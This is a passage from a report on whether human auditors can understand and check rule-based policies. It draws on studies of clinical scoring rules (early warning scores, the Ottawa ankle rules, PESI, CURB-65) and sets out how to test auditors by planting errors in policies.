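Clifton and colleagues argue that some of the errors in their data predicted a patient's next readings better than the correct score did, because staff noticed patients improving or getting worse before the score changed. When staff recorded an alert that the readings didn't justify, the next set of readings did justify one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after an error-free set with no alert. When staff missed an alert that was due, the next set needed no alert 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correctly recorded alert. If the staff's correct predictions don't count as errors, the share of missed alerts in complete sets falls from 30.0% to 8.0%.

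If this is right, counting every departure from a rule as a mistake would make skilled people look incompetent. But careless mistakes could produce much the same pattern. If a patient's correct score is 3, one point below the threshold, a one-point scoring error causes a false alert, and a one-point rise by the next reading causes a real one. Both are much less likely for a patient with a score of 0. False alerts will therefore tend to come from patients who were already close to needing a real one, even if nobody noticed anything unusual. Likewise, a small error can put a score of 4 below the threshold but not a score of 9, and the patient with the 4 is more likely to be correctly scored below the threshold next time.

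Clifton and colleagues didn't adjust for how close each score was to the threshold, though their figures suggest that it matters. In some sets, staff made a scoring error but correctly recorded no alert. A real alert followed 7.2% of these sets, compared with 4.2% of error-free sets, so patients with faulty scores were evidently sicker to begin with. And 85% of the false alerts were followed by a set that needed no alert, so in most cases the next score gave no evidence that the false alert had predicted anything.

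A correct alert should lead to treatment, which makes the next set of readings more likely to be normal. Yet missed alerts, which led to no such treatment, were followed more often than correct ones by a set that needed no alert. Some staff may therefore have judged rightly that a patient was in no danger, though the data can't show how many.

Lockwood and colleagues provide a better test by comparing scores worked out by nurses with scores calculated automatically for the same children. If the nurses' departures from the scoring table contained much useful information, the automatic score should have predicted emergencies less well. Across 23,514 pairs of scores, the automatic score predicted emergency calls, unplanned transfers to intensive care and other signs of serious deterioration about as well as the nurses' score or better. However, the automatic score also used newer ranges for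 normal vital signs, which could have made up for some lost information.

Lockwood and colleagues suspect that nurses adjusted the score to match how worried they were. A nurse who wasn't worried might enter a 0 or 1 without checking the table, and a worried nurse might enter more points than the table allowed. A score produced this way can't warn staff about a patient before they become worried, and other people will mistake the nurse's opinion for a calculation. Clifton and colleagues propose giving staff concern its own points, so that it counts without changing the rest of the score.

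Clinicians also disregard scores they have calculated correctly. In Amsterdam, van Galen and colleagues asked staff what they had done about critical scores. In 78 of the 247 cases with an answer, nobody had contacted a doctor. Doctors who were contacted often took no action, usually because they didn't find the situation alarming. Difonzo reports other reasons for not calling an emergency team, including a belief that the situation was under control and, among 15.4% of nurses in a Canadian survey, fear of criticism. A test for auditors should therefore have separate questions about what the policy will do and whether that is right. Otherwise, someone who understands the policy but objects to it will get the same mark as someone who has misread it.

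### Readers with the text in front of them

An auditor can look up a forgotten condition, so the memory tests matter mainly for people who supervise a system without its rules in front of them. Physicians interpret a short rule consistently when they have help. *Implementation of the Ottawa Knee Rule for the Use of Radiography* reports a trial in which agreement on how to interpret the rule was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.91). The physicians had attended a brief lecture and had a pocket guide and wall posters of the rule (Huffman 1998, *Tips from Other Journals*).

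But clinicians who have the text still make mistakes in applying it. The nurses in Colorado carried the scoring table on a card attached to their badges, and the staff in Amsterdam had received cards with the protocol. Interruptions and busy wards explain some of their errors, but Clifton and colleagues cite a classroom study in which nursing staff made many mistakes just copying vital signs from a list onto a chart. In another study, staff made more errors on the ward than in the classroom, even when they used a handheld computer.

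The three reviewers in the study by Perren and colleagues did the work that most resembled an audit. Two were experienced intensive care doctors and the third was a nurse with special training in the score. They had written definitions, worked from the records after the event and had no patients waiting. Even so, they initially disagreed on 171 of 1,800 items, and these disagreements affected 94 of the 120 scores. Half of the disagreements arose because someone had overlooked information in the records, and about a fifth came from unclear definitions. An auditor whose system stores every input in a labelled field would avoid most of the searching, but would still have to decide whether a condition such as "has returned the item" is met when a customer has sent back half an order.

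The reviewers' totals were nevertheless very close, because a small mistake may barely change a points score. In Oxford, 81% of the complete sets with an error still led to the right decision about an alert. Mistakes may matter more in a decision list, where an auditor who misjudges one condition near the top can stop at the wrong rule or pass the right one, and no later rule will correct the mistake. Error rates from points scores could therefore be too low for policies in other forms, even if auditors work more carefully than ward staff.

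None of these studies asked clinicians to find a fault in a rule. The staff in Amsterdam who dismissed a critical score came closest, because they judged whether its warning made sense for a particular patient. But van Galen and colleagues didn't report how often those judgments were right, and a nurse can correctly ignore one alarm without working out which part of the score caused it or which other patients the same fault will affect.

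## Setting a size limit and testing it on the auditors

No experiment has found the size at which auditors stop understanding a policy. Anyone who needs a limit has to estimate one from times and error rates that researchers measured on small policies, then test it on the people who will do the auditing. The limit depends on the task, because some tasks get harder much faster than others as a policy grows.

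### Time to check a sample of cases

Suppose an auditor works out by hand what a policy does in 500 sample cases. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, each extra line added about one second to the response time and each extra concept added about six. A policy with r rules and c named concepts would therefore add about r + 6c seconds to each case. For the table, we assume that there is one named concept for every ten rules and that the auditor needs every concept in every case.

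| Rules | Named concepts | Added time per case | 500 cases, rules only | 500 cases, rules and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16 seconds | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 30 | 3 | 48 seconds | 4.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 160 seconds | 13.9 hours | 22.2 hours |

Lage and colleagues tested up to ten lines and five concepts, so only the row for 10 rules lies within their range. The other rows are extrapolated on the assumption that the hundredth rule takes no longer to skip than the tenth.

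The table shows added time, not total time, because the researchers subtracted each person's average before they estimated the effects. *RuleMatrix* (2018) gives a rough idea of the total. Nine people used a visual tool to answer questions about a list of 20 rules. They averaged 14 minutes 43 seconds for 12 tasks, or about 74 seconds per task, and were right most of the time. At one second per rule, the length of the list accounts for only 20 of those 74 seconds. If the other 54 seconds stayed the same at every size, 500 cases would take about 9 hours with 10 rules, 12 hours with 30 and 21 hours with 100, not counting any time added by concepts. Ten times as many rules would take 2.4 times as long. Some of the tasks required comparing several rules, though, so 54 seconds may be too high an estimate for just working out a decision.

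The estimates could be too high, because a reader of a decision list can stop at the first rule that applies, and someone who has done 300 cases will know where to look. They could also be too low, because people get tired, and naming the concepts instead of writing them out added 8 to 13 seconds to each answer, which the table doesn't include. Asking a counterfactual question about every case would add 14 to 21 seconds each, or two to three hours over 500 cases, whatever the size of the policy.

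Time therefore doesn't sharply limit an auditor's ability to work out decisions. An auditor could check 500 cases against 100 rules in a week if they didn't make too many mistakes.

### How mistakes add up

In the study by Clifton and colleagues, ward staff made an error in 16.9% of complete sets of readings. Each set took six steps, five to look up the points for each vital sign and one to add them. If every step has the same independent chance p of a mistake, the share of sets without an error is (1 − p)^6 = 0.831, so p is about 3%. At that rate, a person would make at least one mistake in 31% of 12-step decisions and 46% of 20-step decisions.

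Neither assumption holds. The steps weren't equally hard, since the same figures imply an error rate of about 3.5% for each look-up and 0.9% for the addition. Errors also clustered, and the error rate per step was about 0.5% within a run of zero scores and 12.5% in the first set after such a run.

Clifton and colleagues give separate error rates for five such situations. Extrapolating each rate separately and averaging the results gives 28% at 12 steps and 38% at 20, instead of 31% and 46%. When mistakes cluster, many of the mistakes from extra steps fall on decisions that were already wrong, so the simple formula overstates the effect of length.

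The formula can also greatly underestimate errors. It predicts errors in 37% of scores with 15 items, but nurses made errors in 93% of scores using the 15-item SAPS II, because those items were harder to judge. Clifton and colleagues cite a 36% error rate for a similar score. If that score also took six steps, the formula based on this rate predicts errors in 59% of scores at 12 steps and 77% at 20.

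A step in this calculation is a condition the reader has to judge. A rule the reader can skip at a glance doesn't count as a step, because the reader is unlikely to get it wrong.

An auditor who wants at most 10% of decisions to contain a mistake can solve 1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.1 for n, the number of steps, where p is the chance of a mistake at each step. The limit is three steps if p is 3% and about 20 if p is 0.5%. Because the limit depends so heavily on p, a firm should measure p by giving its own auditors cases with known answers.

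### Comparing rules with each other

An auditor often has to consider how rules interact to find a wrong one. The table shows how many pairs of rules a policy contains when all its rules overlap, and how long comparing them would take at 30 seconds per pair. The 30 seconds is a guess, since none of the reading experiments timed this task.

| Rules | Pairs | Time for all pairs | Groups of three | Time for all groups of three |
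|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 minutes | 120 | 1 hour |
| 30 | 435 | 3.6 hours | 4,060 | 34 hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 41 hours | 161,700 | 1,348 hours |

A policy with 100 rules has 110 times as many pairs of rules as a policy with 10. Checking every pair would still miss faults that involve three rules, such as the dead rule in the refund agent's policy. Even at five seconds each, checking every group of three in a 100-rule policy would take more than five working weeks.

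A decision tree avoids this problem because every situation leads to exactly one end point, so an auditor needs to read each path only once. At 30 seconds per path, a tree with 100 end points would take 50 minutes. However, the paths are longer than the rules of an equivalent list, and the auditor still has to decide whether the action at each end point is right.

That decision gets harder as it depends on more facts at once. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports an experiment in which people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions. The effect of each variable depended on the values of the others, so people could not deal with the variables one at a time. Speed and accuracy fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

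*An alternative to the black box*, a paper on job-scheduling strategies, applies the four-variable limit to decision trees by letting them test no more than three variables after the first. This cap is too strict for someone who only has to trace the tree, because they can finish each test before starting the next. It is more reasonable for an auditor who has to judge how several conditions work together, such as whether three safeguards leave any case uncovered.

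### Memory and the number seven

People often cite seven as the number of things a person can keep in mind. The figure comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on memory and perception. People who heard a list once could repeat about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five short words. Miller argued that the limit applies to chunks, meaning familiar units of any size. For example, the psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. Seven also appeared in experiments on telling tones apart, but Miller considered that a different kind of limit and suspected that the match was a coincidence.

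Later estimates are lower. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, estimate that working memory holds about three or four items or chunks. In their experiments, people saw up to 12 items in sets, such as three colours followed by three shapes. When pauses separated the sets, people gained about 2.8 items from the other sets for each item they lost from the first. Without the pauses, they gained 1.4. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan also mention a person who could repeat about 80 digits after a year of practice. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

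The figures seven and four describe how many chunks people can retain for a few seconds after seeing them once. They don't limit the number of written rules an auditor can understand, because the auditor can reread them. The number of chunks in a rule also depends on the reader. "If the account has a fraud flag, refer" may be one chunk to a fraud investigator and three to a newcomer. People who use rules for years store them in long-term memory, which has no comparable limit. Working memory matters when a reader has to hold an intermediate result, such as the answer to the original case while working out a changed one.

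If an auditor has to recall a policy soon after reading it, four or five short rules is a reasonable first guess. This guess extrapolates from digits and colours to rules, and practice should raise the number. But the Canadian survey on the ankle rules showed that years of use don't guarantee exact recall. If people must remember a policy, the results on pauses suggest dividing it into short, clearly separated groups of rules.

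### Limits for each task

An auditor without software can write out every situation to state what a policy never does. Tracing a small tree took about 10 seconds in the model by Rawshan and colleagues. If each situation also takes 10 seconds, the task takes 5 minutes for five yes-or-no variables, 21 minutes for seven, 2.8 hours for ten and more than 70 working weeks for twenty.

There is some evidence on how well people can work out the decisions of policies with slightly more than ten rules. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) compared a 31-node decision tree with a much smaller rule list, both imitating a model for diabetes risk. People answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about the list.

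| What the auditor must do | Starting limit | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out one decision | 10 rules, or a tree of about 30 nodes | Accuracy held up to 10 lines; people also did well with 20 rules in a visual tool and with a 31-node tree | Moderate up to 10 rules, weak above |
| Check a proposed decision | 10 rules | The alien experiments | Moderate up to 10 rules, none above |
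| Answer a counterfactual question | 10 rules, with a second reader | Length had no clear effect on accuracy, but people made many mistakes at every length | Moderate on the difficulty, weak on the limit |
| Recall the rules without the text | 4 or 5 short rules | Extrapolated from memory for digits, colours and shapes | Weak |
| Find a wrong rule | 10 rules | 45 pairs, at an assumed 30 seconds each | Very weak; people approved faulty rule sets short enough for a paragraph |
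| State what the policy never does | 7 yes-or-no variables | 128 situations, at an assumed 10 seconds each | Arithmetic only |

Three of the tasks have a limit of ten rules mainly because the largest experiments stopped there. Auditors may well manage 20 or 30, but a firm should test this before relying on it.

A single size limit may still be worth quoting. Developers can design for it, and buyers can check a policy against it in a minute without running an experiment. A fixed limit also makes it harder for someone with a deadline to argue that a 60-rule policy is readable.

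But a count of rules is easy to manipulate. A developer can meet a limit of ten by joining 20 rules in pairs with "or", which leaves the reader with as many conditions as before. The 31-node tree shows that a larger policy can be at least as easy to use as a smaller policy in a different form. One number also can't suit every task. A limit of five would rule out many policies that people can follow well, while a limit based on whether people can follow a policy's decisions would approve policies with faults that nobody can find.

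A fixed number of rules is more useful as a trigger for extra checks than as a limit on a policy's size. For example, a firm could test its auditors on any policy with more than ten rules, or analyze the policy with software. It should still check smaller policies for wrong rules, because people miss those in short policies too.

### What earlier tests with planted errors found

The best way to find out whether auditors notice wrong rules is to plant some in a policy and count how many they find. There appears to be no published test in which people looked for planted errors in rule-based policies of several sizes. Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment comes close, but participants only had to say whether a rule set was valid and did not have to find the fault.

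People have looked for planted faults in other kinds of AI model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. None of the three kinds of explanation was effective in revealing the defect to participants who didn't know that the model might rely on such a signal. Only one kind helped those who did know, and only when the signal was easy to see.

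*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that people judged whether a model was defective mainly from its predictions, even when they also had explanations. Auditors of a policy may likewise look at a few decisions and hardly read the rules, but a few decisions may not reveal a flaw. When crowd workers in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) looked for a planted bug in how a model handled missing values, a handful of data points didn't contain enough information to find it. Two of the explanation methods helped people find the bug, while a third was less useful.

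Experts also misread the tools they use for such work. *Interpreting Interpretability* describes a study that observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two popular tools to look for common problems in models. The participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test closer to auditing a text. Machine-learning researchers received a paper written by an AI agent, along with its code, and looked for 36 inserted errors. A language model had inserted the errors and graded them as easy, medium or hard. The groups were very small, so the test's design is more useful than its result.

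The most complete design to copy comes from a test of an AI auditor. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed these with the eight originals. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could ask the models for predictions but couldn't see how they worked. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. All three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The result doesn't show how well people would do, but most of Liu and Yang's precautions would also suit a test of people.

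### Building the test

A firm can start with policies of, for example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rules, drawn from its own field and written in the format its auditors will use. The auditors also need a separate statement of what each policy should do, because without one they can't tell a wrong rule from a rule they don't like.

The errors should be of several kinds. In the refund agent's policy, for example, they could include:

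- a wrong threshold, so that rule 2 applies above 5,000 instead of above 500;
- a wrong action, so that rule 3 refunds instead of referring;
- a lost condition, so that rule 2 refuses every request over 500, whether or not the item is back;
- a wrong order, with rule 4 above rule 3;
- a missing rule, with rule 3 deleted;
- a narrow exception, such as a new first rule that refunds any request between 610 and 615.

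Missing rules deserve a large share, because omissions are especially hard for AI auditors to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), an AI assessor caught 86% to 91% of flaws present in a text but only 45% of omissions. People may have the same weakness, since they can't reread a missing rule.

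Narrow exceptions test whether auditors read the rules or just try typical cases. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes planted flaws, one of which affected only requests with a certain volume between 212.5 and 215.5 cubic centimetres. An auditor who tried only multiples of ten would miss it.

Before the test, software should confirm that each seeded error changes at least one decision. For example, changing the action of rule 5 from "refer" to "refuse" has no effect, because no request reaches that rule. Liu and Yang had a similar problem when they drew a risk factor to reverse that had almost no effect in the original model, so they replaced it before the audits began.

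The errors should also be sparse. A policy with a fault in every third rule is unrealistic, and auditors would soon learn to suspect every rule. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a way to spread errors out. Each scientific paper had four versions, one clean and three with four errors each. The three faulty versions together covered four types of error at three levels of severity, with each combination appearing once. Each auditor should see only one version of a policy, because they could find the errors by comparing versions.

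The test needs clean policies, with no seeded errors, to count false alarms. An auditor who objects to every rule will find every seeded error, and a test without clean policies would give that auditor a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems in each audit of a clean model, more than the 10.0 it listed for flawed ones. The testers should also check each false alarm by running the policy, because it may be a real fault that was already there.

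The people who take the test should have the same training, tools and hours as those who will do the audits. They shouldn't know in advance which kinds of error to expect, since the results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that faults are much harder to find without that information. Liu and Yang acknowledge this weakness in their own study, where the instructions to GPT-6 Astra listed the three kinds of problem.

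After each policy, auditors should also say how confident they are that no error remains. If they say 90% for 20 policies, about 18 of those policies should have no undiscovered errors. Auditors who have missed errors can ask for help if they know they may have missed some, but will approve the policy if they are sure they haven't.

### How many errors to seed

The firm should set the pass mark and the scoring rules before anyone takes the test. For instance, an auditor might get credit only for naming the faulty rule or describing a situation in which it gives the wrong action. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* uses a stricter standard, counting an audit as a success only if its verified claims cover at least half of the failures the planted flaw causes.

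Suppose the auditors find all 30 seeded errors. If their true miss rate is m and each find is independent of the others, their chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^30, which falls to 5% when m is 9.5%. A perfect score therefore rules out a miss rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, but the auditors could still be missing one error in 11. After a perfect score, this upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

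The next table gives the number of seeded errors needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 10% or 5%.

| Errors the auditors may miss | For a miss rate of at most 10% | For a miss rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Many good auditors would fail a short test that required a perfect score. A team that misses only 5% of errors has a 21% chance of finding all 30 errors in a test. If the test has 61 errors and allows two misses, the team's chance of passing rises to 41%, and a pass still shows that the miss rate is at most 10%.

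These numbers apply to each policy size separately, so testing four sizes with 30 errors each takes 120 errors. A firm with few auditors may prefer to test only the size it wants to use. The numbers also apply to all kinds of error together. If the 30 errors include five of each of six kinds, finding all five missing rules only shows that auditors overlook no more than 45% of missing rules.

Having more people look for the same errors adds less information than it seems to. Liu and Yang divide the number of results by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of results for each flaw and ρ is the correlation between them. Their three audits of each model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 results counted as only 24. The auditor found 96% of the flaws, but with so few effective results, the 95% confidence interval was 80% to 99%. If ten people each look for the same 30 errors, the 300 results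 count as about 81 when ρ is 0.3 and only 30 when it is 1. If nobody misses an error, ρ can't be estimated, and the safe choice is to count the 300 results as 30.

### Signs of a failed or misleading test

If auditors pass at 20 rules and fail at 40, the firm has a limit of 20 for that kind of policy and those auditors. But if they do equally badly at every size, a smaller policy won't help, and the cause is more likely to be poor training or an unclear statement of what the policy should do. If they find most wrong thresholds but few missing rules, a checklist of the rules the policy should contain may help more than shortening it.

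If every auditor finds every seeded error even in the largest policy, that result also needs checking. The errors may be too obvious, or the auditors may have spotted them without understanding the rules. For example, a rule inserted by hand may be worded differently from the rules around it. Before their audits began, Liu and Yang discovered that their software's error messages revealed the code that added the flaws, and they had to hide that code.

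The trial described in *CrossAudit* (2026) used ten clean documents for comparison and 20 faulty ones containing 43 seeded defects in total. The AI auditors were supposed to work without the answer key, but a mistake in a settings file exposed it, so the researchers could no longer claim that the test was blind. An automatic check also caught five examples of a class of defect that they had listed as detectable only by reading. They reported the results as exploratory. A firm that finds a leak like this should discard the score and repeat the test with new errors.

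The scoring rules can mislead too. Liu and Yang classed 60% of the GPT-6 Astra problem reports they could check as false, using a standard they had fixed in advance. When they looked again, most of those reports described real features of the models, but the features were smaller than the standard required. If the firm first tried out its scoring on a few people, it would find such a mismatch and could correct it before setting the pass mark.

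Even a well-run test measures only how well auditors find errors like the planted ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how planted errors compare with real ones in papers, and the same is true of policies. Faults the firm has already found and fixed in its own policies are the best source of realistic errors, as long as the auditors taking the test haven't seen them. But someone managed to notice these faults, so a test built from them may still be too easy.

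## Making a rule smaller: how medicine does it and what it costs

If a firm's policy has 60 rules and its auditors can cope with only 20, someone has to shorten the policy. Medical researchers have done this for decades. A clinical rule starts as a long list of findings that might matter, and researchers remove most of them before anyone uses the rule. Sometimes others later shorten a rule already in use. Hospitals record what happens to patients afterwards, so researchers can tell fairly precisely what is lost by shortening the rule and which patients are affected.

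### Deriving the ankle rules

Researchers first define the outcome the rule has to predict. Stiell and colleagues, who developed the Ottawa ankle rules, counted fractures but left out chips of bone no more than 3 millimetres across, which matter little for treatment. A rule that had to catch every chip would probably have needed more conditions or sent more people for X-rays.

The next step is to list candidate findings. Emergency physicians examined 750 patients and recorded 32 findings for each. A second physician independently examined some of the same patients, so the researchers could drop findings on which two examiners often disagreed.

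The share of patients on whom examiners agree is a poor measure of this. Two examiners who both seldom report a finding will agree about most patients by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of patients on whom the examiners agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two physicians each find tenderness in 30% of patients. By chance they would agree on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.62. Now suppose each reports a deformity in 5% of patients and they agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16, although the physicians agree more often than they did about tenderness. Researchers often want a kappa of about 0.6 or more before they let a finding into a rule.

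Many articles on clinical decision rules don't report this check. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, cites a review in which only one of 32 such articles reported how consistently examiners judged the individual findings. Small disagreements on single criteria also add up. When senior and junior physicians applied the NEXUS neck rule to the same patients, they disagreed on each criterion 5% to 15% of the time and on the overall result 23% of the time.

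Researchers mostly use regression or recursive partitioning to choose among the remaining findings. Regression weights each finding by how much it changes the odds of the outcome when the other findings stay the same. Recursive partitioning builds a decision tree using software that tries every finding, picks the one that best separates patients with fractures from those without, and repeats the search within each group. Stiell and colleagues used both methods. Partitioning suits a rule that must miss almost nothing, because researchers can keep splitting groups until one contains no fractures.

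Regression produces weights such as 0.83, which are hard to add up at a bedside, so researchers usually round them to whole points. The ankle rules are even simpler because every finding counts the same.

Finally, the researchers set the threshold. Under the ankle rules, a single finding is enough to justify an X-ray if the patient also has pain in the relevant area. According to Morgenstern, a different cut-off would have caught 96% of fractures and avoided many more X-rays, but the researchers assumed that clinicians would reject a rule that missed any fractures. This was a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and someone who reads only the finished rule can't tell there was an alternative.

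### Testing a rule on new patients

A rule usually performs best on the patients researchers derived it from, because choosing the criteria also picks up coincidences in those patients' data. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for people who have fainted, had a sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the rule catches) of 96% to 98% in its first two studies. Morgenstern reports that its sensitivity in later studies by other groups was mostly about 90%, and 74% in one. Researchers therefore validate a rule on patients whose data they didn't use to derive it.

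Validation led Stiell and colleagues to change the ankle rules. In their 1993 study, physicians applied the original rules to 1,032 new patients. The rules caught all 121 ankle fractures and 48 of the 49 foot fractures, but physicians often disagreed about how to interpret the ankle rule. The researchers ran recursive partitioning again, on 20 findings from these patients. The refined ankle rule no longer included age, whereas the original required an X-ray for everyone aged 55 or over with pain near the malleoli.

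The researchers had used the 1,032 patients to change the rules, so they recruited another 453 for a fair test. The refined rules caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 foot fractures in this group. By the arithmetic used earlier for seeded errors, catching all 50 ankle fractures is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The much lower miss rate now cited for the rules came from pooling thousands of patients in later studies.

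An accurate rule can still fail to improve care, since clinicians may misapply it or ignore it. Researchers also run impact studies, which compare care with and without the rule. Results for the ankle rules are mixed. X-ray use fell at the hospital where researchers had developed the rules and in the eight-hospital trial described earlier. But Morgenstern cites a 1999 study of ten hospitals in which the share of patients X-rayed rose from 73% to 78% after an education programme. That increase may be due to chance.

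The Canadian CT Head Rule, which was meant to reduce brain scans, did worse. In a randomised trial, the share of patients given brain scans rose from 63% to 76% in six emergency departments that introduced the rule, and from 68% to 74% in six that did not. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

### Eleven variables cut to six

The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI) estimates the risk of death within 30 days for someone with a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors use it to find patients who can safely go home. The original version has 11 weighted variables, and the simplified version has six, each worth one point.

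| Finding | Original points | Simplified points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 per year | 1 if over 80 |
| Male sex | 10 | Dropped |
| History of cancer | 30 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 1 for heart failure, chronic lung disease or both |
| Chronic lung disease | 10 | Included above |
| Heart rate of 110 or more | 20 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure under 100 | 30 | 1 |
| Breathing rate of 30 or more | 20 | Dropped |
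| Temperature under 36°C | 20 | Dropped |
| Altered mental status | 60 | Dropped |
| Oxygen saturation under 90% | 20 | 1 |
| Low risk if the total is | 85 or less | 0 |

*Simplification of the pulmonary embolism severity index for prognostication* (2010) describes how researchers tested each of the index's 11 variables separately in 995 Spanish patients and removed those without a statistically significant link to death. They then tried the short version on 7,106 patients from an international registry. It classed 2,569 of them (36.2%) as low risk, and 1.1% of these died within 30 days, compared with 8.9% of the rest.

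The short version is easier to use than the table suggests, because the threshold is a single point and nobody has to add anything up. A patient is at low risk if none of the six findings is present, so an auditor can state the whole policy in one sentence. Only one of the 64 possible combinations of findings counts as low risk. In the original, a young enough patient can have any of several combinations of the other ten findings and still be at low risk, and nobody could list all the low-risk combinations from memory.

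The two versions disagree about some patients in predictable ways. A woman of 45 with a heart rate of 115 and no other findings scores 65 on the original, which puts her in the lowest of its five risk classes. The short version gives her one point and classes her as higher risk. Other patients are rated lower on the short version. An otherwise healthy man of 78 scores 88 on the original, just over the limit for low risk, but 0 on the short version. A woman of 50 whose only finding is confusion scores 110 on the original but 0 on the short version, which leaves out altered mental status even though it has the largest weight in the original. A dangerous finding can fail a significance test in 995 patients because few of them have it.

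In *A comparison of the original and simplified Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index*, Venetz, Jiménez and colleagues (2011) applied both versions to 15,531 patients. The original classed 40.9% as low risk, and 2.3% of these died. The short version classed 36.8% as low risk, and 2.7% of these died. The short version identified about 640 fewer people who could go home, and its low-risk group was no safer. The area under the curve (AUC) also fell from 0.78 to 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

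This comparison probably favours the original, because Venetz and colleagues almost certainly reused the patients in whom it was derived and first tested. *Risk Stratification in Patients with Acute Pulmonary Embolism* gives exactly the same size for that earlier cohort, 15,531 patients. It also describes a 2012 meta-analysis of 50,021 patients in which the two versions performed about equally well.

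Overall figures like these don't show who moved. Vinson, Ballard and colleagues (2016), in *Risk stratifying emergency department patients with acute pulmonary embolism*, counted them among 3,006 cases at 21 American emergency departments. The short version moved 443 people from low to higher risk, and only 0.7% of them died, or about three people. It moved 100 people from higher to low risk, and one of them died. (These counts imply a somewhat smaller net shift than the published shares of low-risk patients, 41.0% and 27.5%, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off.)

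The main drawback of the shorter rule was therefore that several hundred people might have stayed in hospital unnecessarily. Only one of the 100 people who moved the other way died, which is reassuring about that group as a whole. It is weak evidence about confused patients, because the group may have included only a handful of them.

Doctors have largely accepted this drawback. The *2026 Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager, 2026) recommends either version for finding low-risk patients, although the two gave different results for 18% of the people in Vinson and colleagues' study. The guideline also accepts the Hestia criteria, a list of 11 yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient has any medical or social reason to stay in hospital for more than a day.

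The HOME-PE trial randomly assigned patients to the simplified PESI or Hestia and let clinicians overrule either. Clinicians overruled the simplified PESI more often, but similar shares of patients in both groups went home, and harm did not differ significantly. Hestia is nearly twice as long, and its questions cover reasons that clinicians would otherwise have to supply themselves. Shortening a rule can move part of the decision from its text into the exceptions people make, which an auditor who reads only the text won't see.

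### Pneumonia and stroke

Pneumonia has a long and a short score for a similar decision. The Pneumonia Severity Index has 20 variables, including age, five other illnesses and several laboratory results. CURB-65, which researchers developed separately, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. In 2005, Aujesky and colleagues compared the two in 3,181 patients. The long index classed 68% as low risk, of whom 1.4% died, and CURB-65 classed 61% as low risk, of whom 1.7% died. The AUC was 0.81 for the long index and 0.76 for CURB-65. Using five variables instead of 20 lost about as much accuracy as going from 11 to six did for lung clots, which suggests that the number of variables removed is a poor guide to the loss.

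In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology removed only one variable, sex, from the CHA2DS2-VASc score and renamed it CHA2DS2-VA. The score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and helps doctors decide who should take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The original score gave two points each for an age of 75 or over and an earlier stroke, and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, an age of 65 to 74 and female sex. The society's guideline, ESC (2024), recommends prescribing anticoagulants at a score of 2 or more and considering them at 1. The society's reason for the change, quoted in The Hospitalist, was that including gender made practice more complicated for professionals and patients.

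The point for sex helped sort patients by stroke risk in 2007–2008 but not in 2017–2018. Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, followed 144,879 Finnish patients who weren't taking anticoagulants when they developed atrial fibrillation. They compared how the two scores sorted patients into low, moderate and high risk, using an index from −2 to 2. The index rises when the version without sex moves patients who have a stroke into a higher group, or patients who don't have one into a lower group. That version scored −0.118 against the older one in 2007–2008 and 0.070 in 2017–2018. Women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men at the start of the period, but by the end there was little or no difference.

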